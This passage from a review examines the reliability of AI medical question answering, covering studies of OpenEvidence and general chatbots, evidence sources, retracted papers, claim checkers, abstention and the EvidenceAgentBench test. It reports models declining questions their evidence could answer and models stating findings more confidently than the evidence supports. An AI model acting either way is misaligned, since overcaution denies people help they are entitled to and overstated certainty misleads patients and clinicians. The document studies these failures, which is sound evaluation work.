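OpenEvidence scored +24.7% for accuracy, Claude −1.5%, Gemini −2.1% and GPT-5.5 −21.1%. The physicians rated OpenEvidence as more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%, and saw no difference in the rest. OpenEvidence also led on 187 questions from HealthBench, though by less (+14.1%).

None of the researchers has ties to OpenEvidence, but the company helped plan the data collection, sent out the survey and paid the physicians who completed it. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only about 1 in 80 finished. The physicians in the main analysis saw no citations, yet they still rated OpenEvidence highest for the quality of its sources, so part of that rating probably reflects a general impression. The win difference measures only which answer physicians preferred, so both answers in a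 pair could be wrong.

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports on the other evaluation, in which researchers at NYU Langone found that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed both OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI service. They used 500 benchmark questions graded by three AI models, then 100 real clinical questions graded by physicians. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It alleged that the study had serious flaws and that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest because they had earlier asked for access to its software for a hospital system of their own. The researchers stand by their results and disclosures.

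The source of the questions may explain part of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence, and they say the NYU team's clinical questions came from a hospital version of ChatGPT. In each case, the product physicians had chosen for those questions, or a model from the same company, was among the winners. General models may also have seen the benchmark questions in training. The AI graders are another weakness of the NYU study. When Feng and colleagues had three models jointly judge the answers their physicians had compared, the models' ranking of the four systems had almost no correlation with the physicians' (an average of −0.07).

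Two smaller studies found little difference between OpenEvidence and the systems they compared it with. *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* found no significant advantage for the two medical systems over ChatGPT, though OpenEvidence put the right diagnosis first somewhat more often. *Grounded in Consensus, In Step With Emerging Science* (2026) compared OpenEvidence with a chatbot that its authors had built on a curated library about long COVID. GPT-4o scored the answers to 50 questions, and the two systems averaged 4.27 and 4.31 out of 5. Three of OpenEvidence's answers, but none of the chatbot's, received the lowest possible score on at least one measure.

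None of these studies isolates the effect of the library, because the products also differ in their models, prompts and answer styles.

### Curated collections compared with the web

*Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering* (Yeginbergen, Oronoz and Agerri, 2026) made a more controlled comparison by giving the same models different evidence. Nine open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters answered 125 multiple-choice questions from Spanish medical exams, posed in six languages. Each model answered with no evidence, with ten passages from a curated collection (PubMed, Wikipedia, textbooks and the clinical reference StatPearls), with ten web documents, and with an explanation that a language model had written from its own knowledge. The table shows the average share of correct answers when the evidence was in English.

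| Language of the question | No evidence | Curated collection | Model's own explanation | Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 75.6% | 72.5% | 76.0% |
| Spanish | 69.4% | 75.2% | 71.8% | 77.2% |
| French | 69.9% | 74.6% | 71.3% | 78.0% |
| Italian | 69.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 77.7% |
| Basque | 55.6% | 63.8% | 66.2% | 68.2% |
| Kazakh | 54.4% | 62.5% | 64.2% | 66.9% |

Web documents helped at least as much as the curated collection in every language. In English the difference is negligible, since a single question changes one model's score by 0.8 points. For Basque and Kazakh, even the models' own explanations helped more than the curated passages, probably because the models contain the medical knowledge but process the language of the question poorly.

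Fewer than 20% of the English web documents came from well-known sources such as PubMed and Wikipedia, and the rest came from other medical websites. Limiting the search to the well-known sources would have removed most of the pages in the set that worked best. But searches for exam questions rarely return the advertisements and false claims that searches for patients' questions do, and some of the pages may have contained published answers to the exam.

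Yeginbergen and colleagues also conclude that evidence lowers the accuracy of models with 70 billion or more parameters by 2.4% on average, but the results in the table are less clear. With web documents and English questions, Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model fell from 84.0% to 82.4%, while Llama's 70-billion-parameter model rose from 76.0% to 79.2%. Both improved on average over the six languages.

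### Topics and countries that the list leaves out

A search limited to trusted sites can't answer a question that nobody has studied. *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (Low, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenEvidence on 50 clinical questions, with nine physicians reviewing the answers. OpenEvidence gave a relevant, evidence-based answer to 10 of the 27 questions on which published studies existed, but to only 2 of the 23 on which reviewers had found none. The service has changed a good deal since 2024, and the study's lead authors work for the maker of a rival product that generates new studies from patient records. But any search limited to a fixed set of sources still has this problem, which also affects patients with rare combinations of illnesses, whom clinical trials often exclude.

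A model may also fail to find the right document even when the library contains it. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tested four open models that searched PubMed and a similar European database for answers to 65 questions. Each question came from a recent review by Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of trials. Answers failed in 2.3% of cases when the model had read the right review, and in 29.8% when it had never retrieved it. Reviews for harder questions may also be harder to find, which would explain part of the gap. Good sources didn't prevent overconfidence either. In 19% to 33% of attempts, depending on the model, the wording didn't match the certainty of the evidence, usually because it was too strong. For example, a model might write that a drug works when the review found only that it may help.

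A list of trusted sites drawn up in one country can lead to poor advice in another. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries asked OpenEvidence about ten common conditions, telling it where they worked. They rated about 88% of the answers completely or almost entirely accurate, but answers to searches from the United States matched management guidelines better and seemed more valuable to the clinicians. The study is small, and the clinicians who ran the searches also rated the answers. A Düsseldorf patient who used the two sites from the neurology experiment would get American recommendations, which may differ from those a German doctor follows. Language is also a problem, because well-known sources supplied less than 0.03% of the non-English web documents in the study by Yeginbergen and colleagues.

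### Retracted and outdated pages on good sites

Trusted sites also contain old and discredited pages. Journals retract papers when they find serious errors or fraud, but usually leave them online with a notice. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) randomly sampled 400 papers retracted at least two years earlier and found 397 of them in OpenAlex, an open index of research. Other works had cited 53% of those 397 papers a year or more after their retraction. A model that reads one of these later works may repeat the retracted result without opening the retracted paper.

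Models don't reliably point out retractions. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4o mini wrote 6,510 reports on the quality of 217 papers that were retracted or under suspicion. None of the reports mentioned these problems. In another study, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted articles about stem cells in their answers.

This problem is fairly easy to reduce, because OpenAlex marked 392 of the 397 papers as retracted, and software could remove such papers before the model sees them. *Dead Science Walking* also proposes a score for answers:

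score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning ÷ all citations that support a claim)

An answer with five supporting citations would score 0.8 if one of them was to a retracted paper without a warning. Neither check would catch a guideline that a medical society has replaced but left on its website, since nobody retracts a guideline for being old. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that outdated guidance can be worse for a model than no guidance.

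### Who draws up the list

The Düsseldorf researchers could limit the search to two domains because neurology has well-defined guidelines from one large society. They expect the method to work in other fields, but say the gain may depend on the quality and availability of guidelines there. For a service covering every illness, someone has to choose hundreds of sites, decide between societies that disagree and keep the list up to date.

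Commercial interests can affect which sources are included. OpenEvidence depends on licensing deals for some of its content, so a journal may be missing because OpenEvidence and the publisher couldn't agree on terms. A search company that maintained a list of trusted sites could also favour publishers it has contracts with. Users could judge this only if the company published the list.

Even people without such interests disagree about which sites to trust. WebFilter's prompt lists Wikipedia as a trusted domain, but Seo and colleagues gave wikis their lowest score for medical subjects.

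## Can an unsupported answer be caught before someone relies on it?

Software can catch many unsupported statements before a patient reads them, but it misses many too, and checking an answer against the cited page can't catch a false statement that the page supports. In tests on cancer and neurology questions, a checker that consulted treatment guidelines found only about half of the false statements. A system can also decline to answer when it has little evidence, but models often misjudge when to do so. Readers are left to catch the remaining errors, but they rarely open the links.

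### Checking each statement against its source

A checker compares each statement in an answer with its source, as the software did in the audits of AI Overviews and chatbots. It usually reports that the source supports the statement, contradicts it, or has too little information to settle it.

Checking that a cited paper exists is much easier than checking that it supports the answer, but it catches few unsupported answers. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer medical questions and cite papers by their PubMed numbers. Every number belonged to a real paper, but the papers did not support 96% of GPT-4o's claims and 86% of GPT-5's.

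Med-V1, the checker that produced those figures, has only 3 billion parameters, so a company could afford to run it on every statement. Jin and colleagues trained it on 1.5 million examples. For these examples, GPT-4o mini wrote claims from PubMed papers, a search found related papers, and three language models voted on whether each paper supported the claim. On 14,274 labelled test pairs, Med-V1 matched the label about 73% of the time, as did GPT-4o and GPT-5. The small models it was built from matched it 51% of the time.

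Med-V1 was marked wrong a quarter of the time, partly because of flaws in the test. Two people re-examined 200 of the verdicts marked wrong and decided that in 139 of them the verdict was defensible or the claim was badly written. If that held for all the verdicts marked wrong, the true error rate would be about 8%. But nobody re-examined the verdicts that matched the labels, and some of those may be wrong too.

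### Which way checkers err

Checkers often reject statements that people would accept. The classifier in the audit of Google's AI Overviews did this, which is why its results needed correcting. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two of the researchers labelled 70 claim-quotation pairs without seeing the model's verdicts. The model agreed with one of them on 91% of pairs and with the other on 89%, and it was stricter in every disagreement.

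*Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) reports that six models checking medical answers treated evidence as refuting a claim it didn't contradict in 6% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. If a product deletes whatever its checker rejects, it could remove a sound warning about side effects because the cited passage doesn't mention those effects.

False alarms also make up a larger share of flags when real errors are rare. Jin and colleagues ran Med-V1 on about 57,000 cited statements in published clinical guidelines, and it flagged about 5% as contradicting their source. Two people reviewed 100 of the flagged statements and confirmed 32. One guideline, for example, cited a trial as evidence that leg exercises before knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks later, but the trial had found no lasting benefit. Many of the other flags came from unclear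 claims or from checking only the abstract of a paper. A human editor could work through such a list, but an automatic system that acted on every flag would do more harm than good.

The results also depend on which model does the checking. When Zhang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek with xAI's Grok 4.3 as the checker, the share of GPT-5.4's quoted claims that counted as fully supported fell from 77% to 64%. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), two biotechnology students and two language models graded 100 outputs on biomedical claims, and their agreement was low on every measure. The researchers deliberately included difficult cases, so graders would probably disagree less on ordinary answers.

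### Asking for the exact words

A developer can make checking easier by requiring a quotation for every claim. Ordinary software can then confirm that the quoted words appear in the source, and a model or a reader only has to compare the claim with the quotation.

Zhang and colleagues tested 14 models this way on 222 questions written from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Each model received the relevant sections and had to attach a word-for-word quotation to each clinical claim. The table shows four of the models. The last column also counts claims for which a second search found the missing words in sections the model had read.

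| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | Fully supported after a second search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Claude Opus 5 quoted accurately but too little to support everything it said. In one answer, it advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation included the recommendation and the dose, but not the starting week. A reader who saw a genuine guideline quotation beside the advice could easily miss that the starting week was unsupported.

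Changing the prompt to ask for a quotation that supported every point in the claim raised full support by 11 percentage points on average, and from 37% to 54% for Claude Opus 5. These conditions were favourable, because the researchers wrote each question from a section of the guidelines. The guidelines may have no section that answers a patient's question.

### Correcting or removing the statement

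Some systems also correct the answer. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at the Technical University of Munich around GPT-4o and a library of cancer guidelines. The system writes an answer from retrieved passages and splits it into single facts, typically seven. For each fact, it searches the guidelines again and uses the seven closest passages to label the fact true or false. It rewrites the facts labeled false and checks them again, up to three times, before revising the whole answer.

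Medical experts compared its labels and its final answers with their own judgement on four sets of questions:

| Questions | False facts caught | Flagged facts that were false | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used to design the system | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| New questions on prostate and breast cancer | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Real cases from a hospital's cancer conference | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
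| Neurology | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

The paper's abstract gives a detection rate of up to 80%, which seems to come from the first row. The other three rows are a better guide because the researchers hadn't adjusted the prompts to those questions. The hospital cases improved most, though only one researcher graded them, under supervision.

A checker can be useful even if it catches only half of the false facts. Suppose 3% of facts are false, errors are independent, and each answer contains seven facts. Then 19% of answers contain at least one false fact. A checker that found and corrected half of the false facts would reduce that to 10%.

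Adding worked examples to the checker's prompt can make it flag more facts, both false and true. With no examples, the Munich system caught 44% of the false facts, and 95% of its flags were right. With four, it caught 78%, but only 61% of its flags were right. Vladika and colleagues preferred the second setting because the rewriting step usually left a wrongly flagged fact intact. In the hospital cases, however, rewriting made 17% of the wrongly flagged facts false.

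Another approach is to drop unsupported statements and keep the rest. Shao (2026), in *Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argues that refusing a whole answer wastes good evidence when only one part is doubtful. Shao's system scores each claim for support, conflict and conditions, then states it plainly, states it with its conditions, reports the conflict or omits it. By the paper's own measure, the system let through no unsupported critical claims, compared with about 9% for a system that expressed every claim.

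That result is weak evidence. Software generated the test's labels, which matched a human audit on only 73 of 100 items. A simple rule based only on the type of source and question, without using the evidence itself, chose the right kind of response 93% of the time, compared with 90% for the full system.

### When the source itself is wrong

Even a perfect checker would mark the wellness page's claim about Dupixent as supported if the answer cited that page. Zhang and colleagues warn that a fully supported claim may still be incorrect, incomplete or unsafe, for instance because the guideline behind it is out of date. Med-V1 has the same limitation, since it doesn't assess how good a study is.

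The Munich system avoids part of this problem by checking facts against guidelines instead of the page the answer cites. It would probably catch the wellness claim if its library included a guideline on eczema. But, as with any trusted collection, the system can't check claims about topics its library doesn't cover.

Checking an answer against several papers doesn't guarantee independent evidence, because one clinical trial often produces many papers. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that language models give too much weight to repeated evidence from the same trial.

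### Declining to answer

A system can also check its evidence before writing an answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call retrieved text sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definite, plausible answer to the question. A passage stating that Dupixent treats moderate-to-severe eczema is relevant to both "Can dupixent treat eczema?" and "How much should my daughter inject?", but it is sufficient only for the first. Gemini 1.5 Pro's sufficiency labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

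The test doesn't require the right answer in advance, so it can run on live questions. For the same reason, a text with a wrong answer can pass it, and the wellness page would. *SURE-RAG* (2026) describes a stricter test that examines the drafted answer together with the evidence. It treats unresolved conflict between sources as insufficient, so it would hold back the Dupixent answer if the search had returned both the official page and the wellness page. The system answers only when its score reaches a threshold, and developers track the effect through coverage:

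coverage = questions answered ÷ all questions

A higher threshold lowers coverage, and some of the answers it removes would have been correct. In tests by Joren and colleagues, the strongest models of 2024 still answered 35% to 62% of general-knowledge questions correctly when the text was insufficient. A rule that refused every such question would have lost those correct answers. Joren and colleagues got better results by combining the sufficiency test with the model's own confidence, which raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2% to 10%.

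Models left to decide whether to answer a question sometimes answer when they should decline, or decline when they could answer. In the same tests, when the text was insufficient, they gave wrong answers more often than they declined. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) measured how often models declined questions that the text could answer. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 26% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 21% and a large Qwen model 12%. *MARO* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding a search made models less likely to decline unanswerable questions. It also describes partial abstention, in which a model declines and then answers anyway.

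In medicine, an unnecessary refusal can be harmful too. A system should tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, even if its search found nothing about their other symptoms.

### EvidenceAgentBench

EvidenceAgentBench, Gumus's test of agents that search for Cochrane reviews, also measures whether they honestly report how strong the evidence is. Its 65 questions come from 50 reviews published between July and October 2026, after the published training cut-offs of the major commercial models. Each question asks what a treatment does for a given group of patients. The agent reads abstracts and submits the size of the effect, the harms, its sources and the certainty of the evidence. Certainty is rated on GRADE, the scale from very low to high that reviewers use to rate their trust in a result.

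Another language model, Gemma 4, graded the answers. An answer earned 3 points for the direction of the effect, 2 each for the estimate, for a certainty level close to the review's and for citing two relevant sources, and 1 each for the wording, the harms and a reason for any doubt. It lost 6 points for citing a paper that the agent had never retrieved, 4 for citing an irrelevant source, 3 for overclaiming or giving personal medical advice, and 2 for refusing to answer.

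score = (points earned − penalties) ÷ points available, with a minimum of 0

Any answer scoring below 0.6 counted as a failure. An answer whose only flaw was overconfident wording could score 11 ÷ 12, or 0.92. If it also had an unretrieved source, it would score 5 ÷ 12, or 0.42, and fail.

Four open models answered every question three times with the review available. They then answered 40 of the questions once with the review hidden, along with everything published after its search ended. The table compares the average scores on those 40 questions.

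| Agent | Review findable | Review hidden | Answers submitted when hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0.880 | 0.570 | 39 of 40 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 0.869 | 0.434 | 31 of 40 |
| Muse-Glimmer | 0.884 | 0.432 | 27 of 40 |
| Ornith 1.5 | 0.822 | 0.320 | 20 of 40 |

Agents retrieved the review in more than four out of five runs where it was available. When an agent had read the review, its answer failed only because of citation penalties. But 18% of the answers from agents that had read it described the effect more confidently than the review's level of certainty justified. The agents often named the right level, such as "low certainty", and then wrote that the treatment makes little or no difference as if that were settled, so a patient who read only the first line would miss the uncertainty.

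No agent submitted an answer declining the question, even with the review hidden. In 43 of the 160 runs, the agent gave no answer because it was still searching when it reached the limit of 40 messages. When Gumus re-ran three agents with a limit of 80 messages, two scored about 0.29 higher on the affected questions and the third scored 0.07 higher. All three still scored well below their results with the review available.

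When the review was hidden, scores were low partly because of what Gumus had removed. An AI assistant examined 17 of the failed answers and found that 10 understated the certainty of the evidence, usually because the agent had accurately reported the weaker evidence it could see. Under the rubric, these answers earned little credit for caution, and overconfident answers could be graded leniently. On one question, Muse-Glimmer called the evidence high-certainty, although the review found the effect very uncertain. The same answer later rated the certainty as low to very low. The judge accepted that rating, and the answer scored 0.75.

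Other findings depend on the judge. A second model agreed with Gemma 4 on 94% of the decisions about answers written with the review available. But on a set made up mostly of answers written without it, the second model penalised 43% for irrelevant sources and Gemma 4 only 1%, which changed the agents' ranking. A script drafted the rubrics from facts that Gumus had taken from the reviews' abstracts. When the results came out, physicians had not finished reviewing the rubrics and had not graded any answers. Gumus tested no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the scores can't show how the leading chatbots would do. The finding about wording depends least on the judge, because both models marked down more than a quarter of the answers written with the review available for wording that didn't match the certainty. An AI assistant judged the wording too strong in 78% of the answers that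 Gemma 4 had marked down for this, or about a fifth of the total.

### Leaving the check to the reader

Readers can catch some of what software misses by opening the cited page, but earlier research on AI Overviews found that they rarely do. The links themselves may discourage checking. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which readers took the presence of citations as proof, and note that most links lead to a whole paper or web page, so a busy clinician has to search for the relevant sentence. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds that patients may lack the time, language skills, medical knowledge or database access to check an answer, and that checking starts only once they have a convenient answer.

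Doctors face a milder version of the problem. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study in the United States and the Netherlands, some doctors said that checking which sources a chatbot had used gave them a sense of security. Others relied on their own knowledge or on follow-up questions. Recognising a good publisher is quicker than reading the page, but it doesn't show whether the page supports the answer, as GPT-5's results in CiteTrace showed.

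US rules for medical software also rely on the reader to check the advice. Software that advises health professionals can avoid regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so don't have to rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance on clinical decision support asks developers to explain that basis in plain language. A quotation beside each claim would support this review much better than a link to a long guideline. The exemption covers software for professionals, so it does little for a patient who asks a chatbot about a rash.

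### When nobody records the harm

If all these checks fail, the error may leave no trace. DeVerna and colleagues compare chatbots with older sources of medical advice. A doctor's advice goes into the patient's chart, a harmful drug prompts reports to regulators, and a misleading advertisement stays visible, but a chatbot conversation is normally visible only to the user and the company. A wrongly reassured patient may never connect a late diagnosis with that conversation, because a fluent answer gives no sign of a mistake.

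DeVerna and colleagues propose that people have a right to retrieve their own health conversations, so that a doctor can see what the chatbot told them. Companies would report harmful exchanges, including those they flag internally, to a system like the one for drug side effects. Independent researchers would get continuing access to the products, since companies have little reason to publicise their own failures. The proposal would also limit the sources for health answers to those that medical societies have vetted and, in the United States, extend malpractice liability to chatbots that give medical guidance.

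Companies could adopt most of the transparency measures without waiting for new laws. Reporting would still miss harms that nobody notices, and wider access to conversations would expose private medical details unless rules limited who could see them. The European Union already requires very large online platforms to give researchers access to data, but according to DeVerna and colleagues, compliance has fallen well short of the law. They argue from individual cases and do not estimate how often AI health answers injure people, because they say nobody outside the companies has the records to do so.
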